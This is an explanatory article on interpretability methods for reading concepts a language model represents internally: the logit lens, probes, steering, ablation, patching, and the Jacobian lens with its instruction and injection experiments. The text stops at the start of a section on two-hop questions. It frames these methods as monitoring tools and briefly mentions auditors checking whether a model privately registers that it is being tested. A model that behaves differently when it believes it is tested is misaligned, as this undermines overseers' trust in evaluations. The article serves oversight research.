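# Reading the concepts a language model uses before it answers

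## What an internal concept is and how it can be read

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. A good prediction often depends on something that neither the text nor the continuation mentions. For example, the right continuation of "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" is 8. The obvious way to get there is to identify the animal as a spider and then recall how many legs a spider has, but "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Here "spider" is an intermediate concept, which the model represents between reading the prompt and giving the answer, without writing it.

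A model might also get to 8 without representing a spider, if it has learned that 8 tends to follow talk of webs and legs. We can't tell from the output alone which route it took. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked inside Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found a representation of "spider" in its middle layers. They replaced it with the representation of "ant" and left the rest of the network's state alone. The answer changed from 8 to 6, which would not be expected if the model had only associated 8 with webs and legs.

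Monitoring such a concept means recovering it from the numbers inside the network while the model runs, without relying on what the model writes. An ideal monitor would report "spider" wherever the model represents it in the computation, not report it for a prompt about the legs of a table, and determine whether the answer "8" depends on it. Each of the methods below does part of this. In practice, the concepts of interest are less innocent. For example, an auditor would like to know whether a model represents "this is a test" when its answer doesn't mention tests.

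### From tokens to an answer

Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The network turns each token into a vector, a list of usually several thousand numbers, and then updates that vector layer by layer. The running vector at a token position is the residual stream, and its value at one layer and position is an activation. Write $h_\ell$ for the residual stream after layer $\ell$. Leaving out some rescaling steps, each layer does this:

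$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \text{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Attn is the attention block, which brings in information from earlier positions. MLP is a block that processes each position separately, and $h'_\ell$ is the stream after the attention block's output has been added. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, unrolls this equation to show that the stream at any depth equals the original token vector plus everything the layers have written so far. So layer 25 can still read a concept that layer 20 wrote, unless something in between has written its negative.

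After the last layer, the network multiplies the vector by a fixed matrix $W_U$, the unembedding matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. This gives every token a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. One run from the text so far to a prediction of the next token is called a forward pass. The model then appends a token to the text and starts another pass.

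In the spider prompt, the model has to get from webs to spider to 8 within a single pass. A model can also work the problem out in writing, as a chain of thought, stating that the animal is a spider, then that spiders have eight legs, then the answer. Each written word becomes input for later passes, so both the model and a human overseer can read the word "spider". A chain of thought has no fixed number of steps, whereas reasoning inside one pass is limited to a fixed number of layers (34 in Google's small open model Gemma-3-4b) and can be read only from the model's vectors.

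### Concepts as directions

Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that one can identify across different contexts. "Financial institution" fits this definition, but the word "bank" does not, because it sometimes means the side of a river. The definition also allows for concepts that a network uses but humans have no word for, though most research concerns named concepts.

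A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers look instead for a concept direction, which is a direction in the residual stream associated with one concept. According to the linear representation hypothesis, adding this direction to an activation pushes the model towards the concept, and the extent of the activation along the direction measures how strongly the concept is present. Barez and colleagues find fair support for the hypothesis for some concepts, but enough counterexamples to show that it doesn't hold for all of them.

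A common way to obtain a concept direction is subtraction. Collect a set of prompts $D_+$ that involve the concept and a set $D_-$ that don't, record the activation $a(p)$ for each prompt $p$ at the same layer, and take the difference between the two averages. In the notation of *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025):

$$u = \frac{1}{|D_+|}\sum_{p \in D_+} a(p) \; - \; \frac{1}{|D_-|}\sum_{p \in D_-} a(p)$$

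Subtraction cancels whatever the two sets of prompts have in common but keeps all their differences, including unwanted ones. If the spider prompts also mention gardens more than the others do, the "spider" direction will partly represent gardens. Gurnee and colleagues dealt with this partly by using many comparison concepts. They recorded the activation just before the model's reply to "Tell me about {concept}" and subtracted the average over 100 other concepts. For unspoken concepts, they averaged over prompts that hint at the same concept through different cues and ask different questions about it, so that no single cue dominates.

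The subtraction is crude, but it gives consistent results on small samples. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) fitted a direction on each half of its data and compared the two. Subtracting averages gave directions with a cosine similarity of 0.82, where 1 means identical. A more complex regression method gave 0.29 and separated new examples no better on average.

Suppose now that the residual stream had only three numbers. Spider prompts average (1.6, 2.0, 0.5) and other prompts average (1.0, 1.2, 0.5), so the spider direction is (0.6, 0.8, 0). Let the ant direction, from a similar subtraction, be (0.8, 0, 0.6). Both have length 1. The model reads the web prompt and arrives at the activation $h = (2, 3, 1)$. The score for each concept is the dot product, which multiplies matching entries and adds them up:

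- spider: 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 3 + 0 × 1 = 3.6
- ant: 0.8 × 2 + 0 × 3 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.2

Spider has the highest score, and most of the ant score of 2.2 also comes from spider. The two directions overlap (their dot product is 0.48), so 3.6 units of spider add about 1.7 to the ant score. Real networks probably have this problem on a large scale. According to the superposition hypothesis, they represent many more concepts than they have dimensions, in which case the directions can't all be perpendicular and every score includes a little of the concepts whose directions overlap with its own.

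### The logit lens and the probe

The logit lens needs no averaging, because it borrows directions that the model already has. It takes an activation $h$ from an intermediate layer and treats it as though it had come out of the last one:

$$\text{softmax}(W_U \, \text{norm}(h))$$

Here norm is the rescaling step the model applies before the unembedding. Each row of $W_U$ is the direction for one token, so the lens computes the same dot products as the toy example, but for the whole vocabulary at once. If the vocabulary were only "spider" and "ant", with the two toy directions as rows and no rescaling, softmax would turn the scores 3.6 and 2.2 into probabilities of 80% and 20%.

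*J-Space* (2026), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, applies the logit lens to layers 15 to 30 of Gemma-3-4b as the model processes the text "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The lower of these layers gave vague continuations such as "been", "not" and "a". "Spider" and "legs" appeared only after layer 26, shortly before the answer, "eight", appeared at layer 29.

One reason is that earlier layers store information in a different format from the one $W_U$ decodes. The Jacobian lens corrects for this by estimating how the remaining layers would transform the activation. The vocabulary is another limit, because a concept that takes several tokens to spell has no row of its own in $W_U$.

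A probe is a small classifier that an experimenter trains to read one chosen property from activations. The linear kind computes

$$\hat{y} = g(W h + b)$$

where $W$ and $b$ come from training on labelled examples and $g$ turns the result into a prediction, usually a probability. In the toy case, a spider probe might use the spider direction as its $W$ and −2 as its $b$. The activation then scores 3.6 − 2 = 1.6, and the standard logistic function converts that into a probability of 0.83. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, proposed the method as a way to study what individual layers contribute, and observed that classes became easier to separate with a linear probe the deeper they looked.

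A probe can detect properties that no single token names, but it needs labelled examples and may learn something that merely correlates with the label. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives the example of a probe for grammatical category. "Table" is usually a noun, so a probe that has learned to recognise the word "table" will usually get its category right even if the network doesn't represent categories. Barez and colleagues recommend a standard check, which is to train the same probe on random labels as well. If it does nearly as well on those, its success on the real labels depends more on the probe's ability to learn than on what the network represents.

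### Changing the activation

Reading an activation doesn't change the computation, so it can't show whether the model uses the information found there. To find out, the experimenter has to change the activation and see whether the output changes. There are three common ways to do this.

Steering adds a multiple of a concept direction to the activation: $h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$. With $\alpha = 2$ and the ant direction, the toy activation becomes (3.6, 3, 2.2), and the ant score rises from 2.2 to 4.2. The spider score also rises, from 3.6 to 4.6, because the two directions overlap. Choosing $\alpha$ takes judgment, since a large value can make the output incoherent. In *From Stories to Features* (2026), researchers steered three model families along directions for 1,035 pairs of opposed features, setting $\alpha$ to 0.1, 0.25 or 0.5 of the typical length of the residual stream at each layer.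 They scored each text on whether it expressed the concept, addressed the prompt and was fluent, then combined the scores by harmonic mean so that high scores on two couldn't make up for a very low score on the third. Steering worked in all three families.

Ablation removes a direction instead. With $\hat{v}$ for the direction scaled to length 1,

$$h \leftarrow h - (h \cdot \hat{v})\,\hat{v}$$

Removing the spider direction from the toy activation leaves (−0.16, 0.12, 1), which lowers the spider score to zero and the ant score to about 0.5. Steering tests whether a direction is enough to produce a behaviour, while ablation tests whether the behaviour needs it. Both tests require a comparison with a random direction, since any disturbance changes something. In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, removing a random direction altered the wording of 42 of 50 completions in one half of the data and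 44 of 50 in the other, yet the behaviour under study persisted. Removing the fitted direction left the behaviour in only 9 and 5 completions, respectively. The effect is large but incomplete, so some of the behaviour depends on something else. A null result from ablation is hard to interpret because networks often carry the same information in several places, and an answer that survives the removal of one copy may depend on another.

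Patching replaces all or part of an activation with the corresponding activation from another prompt. For example, a researcher can save an activation from a prompt about ants and insert it at the same layer and position while the model processes the prompt about spiders. If the answer changes from 8 to 6, something in the inserted vector caused the change. Replacing the whole vector shows whether the model uses any information at that position, while replacing only the part along a concept direction tests that concept specifically.

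Gurnee and colleagues swap spider for ant using a variant that needs no second prompt. They compute how much of each direction the activation contains, allowing for the overlap between the directions, and swap the two amounts. In the toy case, the amounts are 3.31 of spider and 0.61 of ant. Swapping them changes the activation to (2.54, 0.85, 2.62) and reverses its scores, from 3.6 on spider and 2.2 on ant to 2.2 on spider and 3.6 on ant. The part of the activation perpendicular to both directions doesn't change.

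### Four claims that are easy to run together

"The model was thinking of a spider" can mean at least four things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

Finding a concept in an activation can mean that the activation contains some information about it, a condition that is easy to meet. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) proves that different prompts almost surely lead to different internal states, and gives an algorithm that recovers the exact prompt from those states. The algorithm works from left to right, trying candidate tokens at each position until one reproduces the observed state. So the activations for the web prompt contain the word "webs" and anything a sufficiently powerful decoder could infer from it, including "spider", whether or not the model ever made that inference. This is also a good reason to prefer simple probes, which are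 less able to make the inference themselves.

A concept is readable if a particular method can recover it on prompts the method has not seen before. *Copied, Mixed or Computed* (Shalev Merin, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, shows that a concept can be present in a model's activations even when a given method reads it poorly. The study made ten copies of each of a set of maths word problems, changing only the last digit of one number, so any difference between the ten activations at the end of the prompt had to come from that digit. A probe given each activation relative to the average of its set of ten read the digit with a mean accuracy of 0.79 to 0.88 in three models and 0.92 to 0.97 in a fourth. Guessing would score 0.10. An ordinary probe, which receives one prompt at a time as any real monitor would have to, scored 0.12 to 0.27. Training on some 45,000 questions raised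 the best result to 0.52. A researcher who had only the ordinary probe might well have wrongly concluded that the digit was absent.

Showing that the model computed a concept, rather than copied it from the prompt, requires further evidence. In the spider prompt, a "spider" probe trained on text about spiders may simply respond to "webs". Shalev Merin found that every token he varied left a trace in the activations at the end of the prompt, including a colour word in a sentence irrelevant to the problem. For arithmetic, he proposes two stricter tests. First, a probe for $a + b$ on the network's activations should outperform a probe that receives only $a$ and $b$ as separate labels, which would show that the network has combined the two numbers somehow. Second, the experimenter changes the plus sign to a minus. If $a - b$ now stands out in the activations where $a + b$ did before, the combination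 depends on the operation in the problem, which a generic blend of the two numbers would not.

Finally, it can mean that the model uses the concept, so that changing the concept changes the answer. Being able to read a concept doesn't guarantee this. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), researchers trained a probe on cases where the model had answered wrongly, and it recovered the right answer from the final layer with an accuracy of 0.739, 37 times the chance rate. Conversely, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025), a study of image models that count objects, found that probes recovered little about the count from some middle-layer activations, although patching those activations flipped the model's answer. Amnesic probing uses ablation to erase what a probe has found, then measures how much the model's performance suffers. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026)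 recounts that the researchers who introduced this technique found that a property's probe accuracy doesn't necessarily track its importance to the task.

### Making a known concept arise

To test how well a reading method works, experimenters need a concept that they have caused the model to represent, so that they know the correct reading. This is called an induced concept. There are five main ways to induce a concept.

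- Instruction: the experimenter tells the model to hold a concept in mind, as when Gurnee and colleagues had Claude concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting.
- Injection: the experimenter adds a concept direction to the residual stream during the forward pass.
- A question that requires it: the experimenter asks something that the model can answer properly only by way of the concept, like the number of legs on the animal that spins webs.
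- Facts taught by fine-tuning: the experimenter trains the model further on chosen or invented facts, then asks a question whose answer depends on one that the prompt leaves out.
- Training towards a known hidden aim: the experimenter trains the model to pursue a goal that it does not announce, and checks whether the method finds that goal.

Testing these tools requires a known concept because they always return something. The logit lens ranks some token first for every activation, even when nothing of interest is going on. *J-Space* remarks that a list with "spider" in it looks convincing because we already know the intended answer. Without that knowledge, we could not sort the list into hits and false alarms or count the misses. An experimenter who induces a concept can count hits and misses, and can run matched prompts without the concept to see how often the method still returns it.

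Such checks can catch bad tests. Shalev Merin's first version of the plus-and-minus test compared how accurately probes could read $a + b$ and $a - b$. He tried it on a model that was one token away from writing the sum, where the sum had to be present, and the test failed to find it. Probes at that point could read almost any function of the two numbers, even a random one, with an accuracy of 0.99 or better, so accuracy couldn't distinguish the sum from the other functions. He replaced accuracy with a measure of how much of the variation in the activations each candidate explains. The new test passed in two fresh cases with known answers and gave no false alarms in 420 synthetic data sets that contained no computed sum (a later batch produced one in 270). If he had started with cases where the answer was unknown, the first test would have led him to conclude that models don't compute sums,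 and nothing in the data would have contradicted that conclusion.

Scoring can be unfair even when the concept is known. Anyone who reads the web prompt can guess "spider" without looking at the activations, and so can a reading method with enough knowledge of its own. This matters most for activation verbalizers, language models trained to describe an activation in sentences. Barez and colleagues cite work showing that standard benchmarks for verbalizers can be solved without access to the inside of the model under study. A score on an induced concept therefore means little unless it is compared with the score from guessing based on the prompt alone.

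## A concept the model is told to hold or is given by injection

The easiest induced concepts to check for are those the experimenter supplies by instruction or injection, because the model doesn't have to infer them. If a readout can't find these concepts, there is little point in trying it on harder cases.

Most of the evidence comes from Gurnee and colleagues, whose main tool is the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. It scores each token in the vocabulary by how much an activation increases the model's tendency to output that token, now or later in the text.

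### The Jacobian lens

Suppose we nudge an activation in the middle of the network and let the forward pass run on. The final-layer vector at that position shifts slightly. So do the final-layer vectors at later positions, because attention carries information forward. For a small nudge $\delta$ at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, the shift at position $t'$ is roughly proportional to the nudge:

$$\Delta h_{\text{final},t'} \approx \frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}} \, \delta$$

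The derivative, or $D_{t,t'}$ for short, is a Jacobian, a square table of numbers. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ gives the change in the $i$th number of the final vector per unit of change in the $j$th number of the activation. This table differs from prompt to prompt, so Gurnee and colleagues average it:

$$J_\ell = \underset{p,\; t,\; t' \geq t}{\text{average}} \; D_{t,t'}(p)$$

The average runs over every position $t$, every position $t'$ from $t$ onwards, and 1,000 prompts $p$ of 128 tokens each, sampled from text like the model's training data. The result is one matrix per layer, which a researcher has to compute only once for each model. The readout is the logit lens with this matrix inserted:

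$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}(W_U \, \text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell))$$

Each token has a direction at each layer, called its J-lens vector. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, write it as $v_w = J_\ell^\top u_w$, where $u_w$ is the row of the unembedding matrix for token $w$. Adding a small vector $\delta$ to the activation changes the token's score by about $v_w \cdot \delta$ on average, so for a given size of $\delta$, the score rises most when $\delta$ points along $v_w$.

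The three-number residual stream from the spider example shows what the extra matrix does. The unembedding scores the vector (2, 3, 1) as 3.6 for spider and 2.2 for ant. Suppose an earlier layer holds the same numbers as (1, 2, 3), and the remaining layers move the first number to the end. The logit lens applies the unembedding directly to (1, 2, 3), which gives 2.2 for spider and 2.6 for ant, so the wrong animal ranks first. In this toy network, $J_\ell$ is the matrix that moves the first number to the end. Applying it before the unembedding gives (2, 3, 1) and therefore the right scores. Real layers do much more than reorder numbers, so $J_\ell$ only approximates them.

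Averaging over prompts separates the model's general disposition to name a concept from the concept's effects on a particular prompt. If a prompt asks about legs, a push towards "spider" raises the score of "8" as well as "spider". Suppose the push adds 1 point to "spider" on each of ten prompts, but adds 1 point to "8" on only one. The average increase is then 1 point for "spider" and 0.1 for "8".

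Counting later positions also matters. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher whom Anthropic asked for a public review, explains why in *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* (2026), using the example "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". At "Jordan", the model already retrieves facts such as "basketball" and "Chicago", before it is clear which will be relevant. "Basketball" is unlikely to be the next word after "Jordan" but plausible soon afterwards, so a lens that considers only the next token tends to miss it. He notes that versions of the J-lens restricted to the current position beat the logit lens only slightly in the quantitative tests.

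### Comparison with the logit lens and the tuned lens

The logit lens is the special case of the J-lens in which $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix. The two lenses agree closely in the last layers but differ earlier. Gurnee and colleagues number layers from 0 to 100 by depth. On one factual question, the logit lens produced only fragments such as "vah" and "valea" below layer 58, while the J-lens gave sensible readings some way below that.

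A third readout, the tuned lens, also fits a linear map for each layer, but it trains the map to match the model's eventual output. This training favours maps that predict the answer early. On a question that the model answers with "red" by way of "Mars", the tuned lens gave "red" from layer 38 onwards and pushed "Mars" down the list. In Nanda's explanation, a fitted map estimates what a model that is thinking about basketball will probably be thinking about at the last layer, including everything it goes on to infer. The Jacobian instead estimates what the model would say if it thought about basketball slightly more, and such a small change isn't enough to set off new inferences.

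Gurnee and colleagues compared the J-lens with the logit lens and the tuned lens on six sets of prompts, each with a known intermediate concept that appeared in neither the prompt nor the predicted output. The J-lens ranked these concepts highest on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest for two-hop questions and word associations, and substantial for multilingual prompts, order of operations in arithmetic, poetry and misspelt words. The tuned lens recovered almost none of the concepts on the association and poetry prompts, where the next token is a full stop or a line break and does not indicate the concept. On the two-hop questions, ablating a J-lens direction also disturbed the output about twice as much as ablating the matching direction from either other lens.

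The order reverses when the lenses are used to predict the model's next token. The tuned lens is best, as expected from its training, and the J-lens is worst, behind even the logit lens through most of the network. Choosing a lens by how well it predicts the next token would therefore mean choosing the wrong one for reading intermediate concepts.

### The J-space and the coordinate swap

A model's vocabulary has more tokens than its residual stream has dimensions, so some combination of J-lens vectors can reproduce practically any activation. It would mean nothing, then, to say that a concept lies in the space these vectors span. Gurnee and colleagues get round this by allowing only a few vectors at a time and no negative amounts. Their J-space is the set of all vectors of the form

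$$\sum_{i \in S} a_i v_i, \qquad a_i \geq 0, \quad |S| = k$$

where $k$ is usually at most 25, roughly the number of J-lens vectors that stand out from chance at a typical position in the middle layers. The J-space component of an activation is the nearest vector of this form. It never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in activations, so most of what the residual stream carries lies outside it, including much of the bookkeeping about syntax. (Murphy and Brostow use "J-space" more loosely, for the whole collection of J-lens vectors.)

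J-lens vectors can also change an activation, through the kind of swap that replaced spider with ant. In symbols, put the vectors for concepts $s$ and $t$ side by side in a matrix $V = [v_s \; v_t]$, and compute the amounts of each as $c = V^\dagger h$, where the pseudoinverse $V^\dagger$ corrects for overlap. Then set

$$h \leftarrow h + V(\sigma(c) - c)$$

where $\sigma$ exchanges the two entries of $c$. Multiplying this out gives a simpler form:

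$$h \leftarrow h + (c_s - c_t)(v_t - v_s)$$

In the toy case, the amounts were 3.31 of spider and 0.61 of ant, so the swap moves the activation 2.70 units away from spider and towards ant. A swap must fail if the activation contains little of either concept, because $c_s - c_t$ is then close to zero and the activation hardly changes.

Results on words named in the prompt fit this. Gurnee and colleagues replaced the model's representation of France with that of China on prompts such as "the capital of France is", and did the same with months, animals and number words. The model gave the answer for the new word in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. The swap worked better when the original word had been stronger in the lens. At normal strength, it worked in 42 of 48 trials with countries and in none with number words. The experiment doesn't show whether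 the model handles small numbers outside the J-space or represents them along directions that don't line up with the number tokens.

### Telling the model what to hold in mind

In the main instruction experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was told to copy "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while concentrating on citrus fruits. Gurnee and colleagues applied the J-lens at "ook", the middle fragment of "crookedly". "Orange" ranked first across a range of layers, and "lemon" sometimes appeared near the top. Other layers gave "fruit", "thoughts", "imagine" and "thinking", which describe the side task generally. In the last few layers, the readout changed to "edly", the fragment the model was about to write. "Orange" can't be a prediction of the next word, because the sentence being copied determines what the model writes next.

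A second instruction was to work out 3² − 2 while copying the same sentence. At the same fragment, the readout moved from "arithmetic" and "math" to "nine" and then, in later layers, to "seven", following the order of the calculation. Neither "nine" nor "seven" appears in the instruction. In a third task, the model silently counted the characters in each line of a passage. After a line of 40 characters, the lens showed "forty" and nearby numbers such as 39, 41 and 43.

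They then ran many trials of each kind. For the categories and the sums, a trial counted as a hit if the target ranked first at any layer and position while the model copied. This hardly ever happened without an instruction, so false positives were rare for these targets. When the model was told to think about the target, it happened on a substantial fraction of trials, and more often in larger models. When the model was told to ignore the target, the rate was much lower but still above the baseline, so the instruction itself had made the target appear. People show a similar effect, thinking of a white bear more often when told not to.

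The comparison with the baseline overstates the instruction's effect, however, because the baseline had no instruction that mentioned the target. In an appendix, Gurnee and colleagues add prompts that name the target without asking the model to do anything with it. On the category and arithmetic tasks, this alone put the target in first place on most trials, and an explicit instruction to focus added only modestly to that. So a researcher who finds "orange" in the lens can't conclude that the model is following an instruction to think about fruit, because the word "citrus" in the prompt may be enough to produce it.

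Attempts to suppress a concept give better evidence of control. With "Do not think about X", the target appeared about as often as when X was merely mentioned, but telling the model that X was irrelevant to the task brought the rate well below that on every model tested. Wording also mattered for counting characters. On Claude Opus 4.5, the share of correct readings ranged from 14% to 56% across phrasings that asked for roughly the same thing.

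Across 40 concepts that the prompt told the model not to think about, suppression almost always failed: the forbidden concept reached the top five words in the readout at some point in nearly every trial. In the finished assistant model, words beginning with "fail" also reached the top five in 93% of trials, and "damn" did in 82%. In the base model, the version before training as an assistant, the figures were 17% and 30%. Neither kind of word appeared when the prompt told the model to think about the concept. Gurnee and colleagues tentatively interpret these words as the model registering its own failure, but add that they might instead be a response to the instruction. Their data can't easily settle this because the model almost never suppressed a concept successfully, which left little to compare with the failures.

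### Injecting a concept

Injection avoids the problem of bare mention because the prompt never names the concept. Jack Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025) used injection to study whether models can report on their own internal states. In the version that Gurnee and colleagues adapted, the prompt tells the model that someone may have implanted a thought in its activations and asks what, if anything, it detects.

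Before anything was injected, the opening of the model's reply was written for it, as a claim to have detected a thought. The model's most likely next word was "elephant". The J-lens had already shown "elephant" while the model was reading the user's message, at the comma after "If so". So the model will name a thought even when none has been injected, if its reply begins by claiming to have detected one. For this reason, an injection counts as detected only when the model names the right concept.

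Next, the experimenters added the J-lens vector for "lightning" across the user's message, and the model reported lightning. Across 100 concepts, it named the injected one in most trials. Certain attention heads appear to carry the concept from the user's message to the reply. When the experimenters disabled the 1% of middle-layer heads that most faithfully relay J-lens vectors between positions, the rate of correct reports fell from 0.54 to 0.09. Disabling the same number of random heads caused no comparable drop.

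The lightning result is somewhat circular. A J-lens vector is by definition a direction that makes the model more likely to say a certain word, so it is not very surprising that adding the "lightning" vector makes the model say "lightning". The timing is more informative, because the vector made the model write "lightning" only at the point in its reply where it had to name the thought. This suggests that the vector makes the concept available for the model to report instead of simply forcing the word out.

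A separate experiment tested whether any direction associated with a concept would work equally well. The prompt told the model to think of an item from a category and then name it. When the model had chosen soccer, swapping the J-lens vector for "soccer" with the one for "rugby" made it answer "Rugby". Across fourteen categories, such swaps brought the target into the model's top five answers in 88% of trials, using only targets that weren't already among its ten most likely answers.

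The experimenters then repeated the swaps with the concept directions they had found by subtraction. They split each direction into a J-space part (made of 16 J-lens vectors) and a remainder, and scaled both to the same size.

| What the experimenters swapped | Share of the concept direction's variance | Target reached the top five |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | – | 88% |
| J-space part of the concept direction | about 6–7% | 59% |
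| Remainder | about 93% | 5% |

Even the 5% seems to have depended on the J-space. A later layer could detect the concept in the remainder and write it back into the J-space. When the experimenters prevented this by holding the relevant J-lens amounts at their original values, the remainder's effect fell to zero.

About 93% of the concept direction's variance has almost no effect on what the model says it is thinking of. A probe that relies on the whole direction could therefore give an accurate reading based mainly on the part that doesn't affect the model's answer. But the outcome measured here was naming a concept, and the J-space consists of directions selected for their effect on naming. The result doesn't show that the rest of the concept direction has little effect in other tasks.

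Murphy and Brostow took the direction from "dog" to "elephant" in Llama-3.1-8B, a text-only model, and rotated it into the internal coordinates of Qwen3-VL-2B, which also takes images, using a rotation fitted on 1,446 other words. When they added the rotated direction to the parts of the network that represent a photograph of a dog, the model's answer changed from "dog" to "elephant", but only for the region of the image where they had added it. If the direction merely forced out a word, the place where they added it shouldn't have mattered.

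### What the lens can miss

Like the logit lens, the J-lens can name only concepts that have their own token. "Photosynthesis" appears as "phot" and "blackmail" as "black", so a reader has to recognise each as the start of a longer word. Nanda points out that many models split numbers into digits, so an intermediate value of twenty-two would have no token of its own even if the model has a direction for it. The vocabulary of the Chinese model Qwen 3.6 27B includes single tokens for whole phrases. Nanda and his students Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia found its tokens for "what does it mean" and "this sentence" high in the readout on ambiguous text, such as crossword clues and the first line of a poem. Steering against these tokens made the model less likely to notice a pun. Nanda suspects that models trained mainly on English have similar concepts that the lens can't show because English has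 no single token for them.

Gurnee and colleagues tried to fix this with a template lens. For each of about 12,700 common words, Claude wrote passages that stop just before the word would naturally come. The researchers averaged the activations at that point, subtracted the average for all other words, and corrected for correlations between dimensions. This lens worked about equally well for words of one to four tokens, while the J-lens got much worse as words grew longer. In one test, replacing Tchaikovsky with Beethoven changed the model's answer about the nationality of *Swan Lake*'s composer from Russian to German. But the template lens sometimes skips to the answer, as the tuned lens does, and someone has to choose its words in advance.

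In roughly the first third of the network, J-lens readouts are mostly noise. The early layers may contain nothing the model could put into words, or the lens may be unable to read them so far from the output. In an experiment that doesn't depend on the lens, Gurnee and colleagues fed Claude blends of two country names. In the early layers, the activation moved smoothly from one country to the other as the proportions changed. From about layer 38, where the lens starts to give sensible readings, the activation settled on one country or the other, switching at a threshold. Something in the model therefore changes at that depth, but this doesn't prove that the earlier layers have nothing to read.

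A readout is also just a list, so one that contains "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the model relates them. Some lists make no sense to a human reader, and Gurnee and colleagues haven't measured how often this happens. Nanda expects many false positives and wants data on their rate. The near-zero baseline in the instruction experiments covers only part of this, because it measures how often the lens wrongly ranked one chosen target first, not how often it ranked anything irrelevant first.

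### Attempts to replicate the results

Nanda and his students tested the lens on Qwen 3.6 27B after Anthropic sent them an advance draft. They averaged over only 25 prompts. This is probably enough, since a lens built from 10 prompts beat both alternatives in the original study. Nanda considers the core claims replicated, but individual experiments had mixed results.

| Experiment | Result on Qwen 3.6 27B |
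|---|---|
| Swapping the concept the model reports | Weak but positive effect |
| Holding a concept on instruction | Moderate success |
| Multilingual prompts and misspelt words | Replicated |
| Word association | Low scores, which Nanda blames on a test that accepted only one answer |
| Two-hop questions | Swapping the final answer worked better than swapping the unspoken step |
| Poetry and arithmetic | Failed |

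He suggests that experimenter error or a less capable model may explain the failures. The effects of instructed or injected concepts therefore appear in models other than Claude, but the only independent test found them weaker.

In another attempt, on the two smaller versions of GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019, the J-lens did worse than the logit lens. The logit lens ranked the model's next token higher at all 11 layers tested in the smallest version, which has 124 million parameters, and at 22 of 23 in the next, which has 355 million. Gurnee and colleagues also found the J-lens worst at predicting the next token, so this result is less damaging than it sounds. But the J-lens also lost at predicting tokens further ahead, which ought to be its strength, and that is harder to explain. These models may be too small. Murphy and Brostow compared 23 language models and found that the arrangement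 of J-lens vectors grows more similar between model families up to about a billion parameters, then levels off. That is only indirect evidence that size explains the GPT-2 result, and the GPT-2 test didn't look for any known intermediate concept.

The same attempt exposed a flaw in a common way of scoring lenses. The final step that both lenses share gives each token a fixed bonus, which correlated at 0.66 with the token's frequency in text, so a lens can score well by favouring commas and spaces. A J-lens with most of its matrix entries set to zero came out ahead at 7 of 11 layers, but only nine different tokens ever ranked first across 60 prompts, all of them filler. Removing the bonus made both lenses' ranks far worse but left the logit lens ahead. Frequency can't explain "orange" in the citrus experiment, since a common token would have come up just as often without the instruction.

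### Whether an instructed concept resembles one that arises in reasoning

A lens that finds "orange" when the prompt says to think about citrus might still miss a concept the model worked out for itself. Some evidence suggests the two kinds of concept are alike. The model had to work out "nine" on the way to "seven", and "nine" appeared in the same kind of readout as "orange". The same vectors also affect ordinary reasoning, since swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the number of legs the model gave.

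But telling a model to hold a concept doesn't seem to produce everything that reading text with that property would. Gurnee and colleagues showed Claude some JavaScript and told it to imagine that the code was in Python. "Python" rose sharply in the J-lens. They also built a probe for Python code and removed its J-space component. The instruction hardly moved this probe, while real Python code moved it a great deal. They found the same with verb tense, parts of speech and capital letters. The instruction shifted the probe by about one standard deviation at most, compared with three to six for text that had the property. Conversely, a sentence in the past tense moved the tense probe by six standard deviations while "past" stayed far down the J-lens list. An instruction can therefore supply the name of a property without the rest of its representation, and ordinary reading can do the opposite.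 Testing a monitor only on instructed concepts would overstate how well it detects properties that the model uses without naming.

Holding a concept also differs from computing one when the model has to do both. When Claude was told to think about citrus fruits and farm animals while copying a sentence, it often represented both at the same token. If one was in the top ten, the other was there 46% of the time, compared with 53% in a control that took the two from separate prompts. When the second task was to work out 3² − 2, the overlap fell to 9%, against 29% in the control, so the fruit and the answer tended to appear at different tokens. The answer also reached the top five somewhere in the sentence in only 72% of trials, compared with 95% without the competing task. How reliably a lens detects a concept the model is told to hold is therefore a poor guide to how reliably it will detect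 one the model has to compute.

The copying experiments also can't test whether the model uses the concept for anything. The model writes the same sentence about the painting whether or not its activations represent oranges, so removing the concept would leave the correct output unchanged. Injection does change the output, but that output is a report of the concept. Testing whether a model reasons with a concept requires a question whose answer depends on the concept but doesn't name it.

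## One unspoken fact: the two-hop question

The answer to a two-hop question depends on something the question doesn't name. To complete "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", a model can work out that the singer is Stevie Wonder and then recall that his mother's name is Lula. Stevie Wonder is the bridge entity, the unspoken link between the two facts. Nobody tells the model to think of him, but anyone who knows the song knows which concept a correct reading of the model would find.

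The model might also get to Lula without using Stevie Wonder as a step, if its training text linked the song to her closely enough. The difference matters when someone wants to correct facts a model has stored. If the model gets to Lula through Stevie Wonder, correcting what it has stored about his mother also corrects its answer about the song. If it has stored the two answers separately, someone has to correct both.

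### Recalling the bridge and using it

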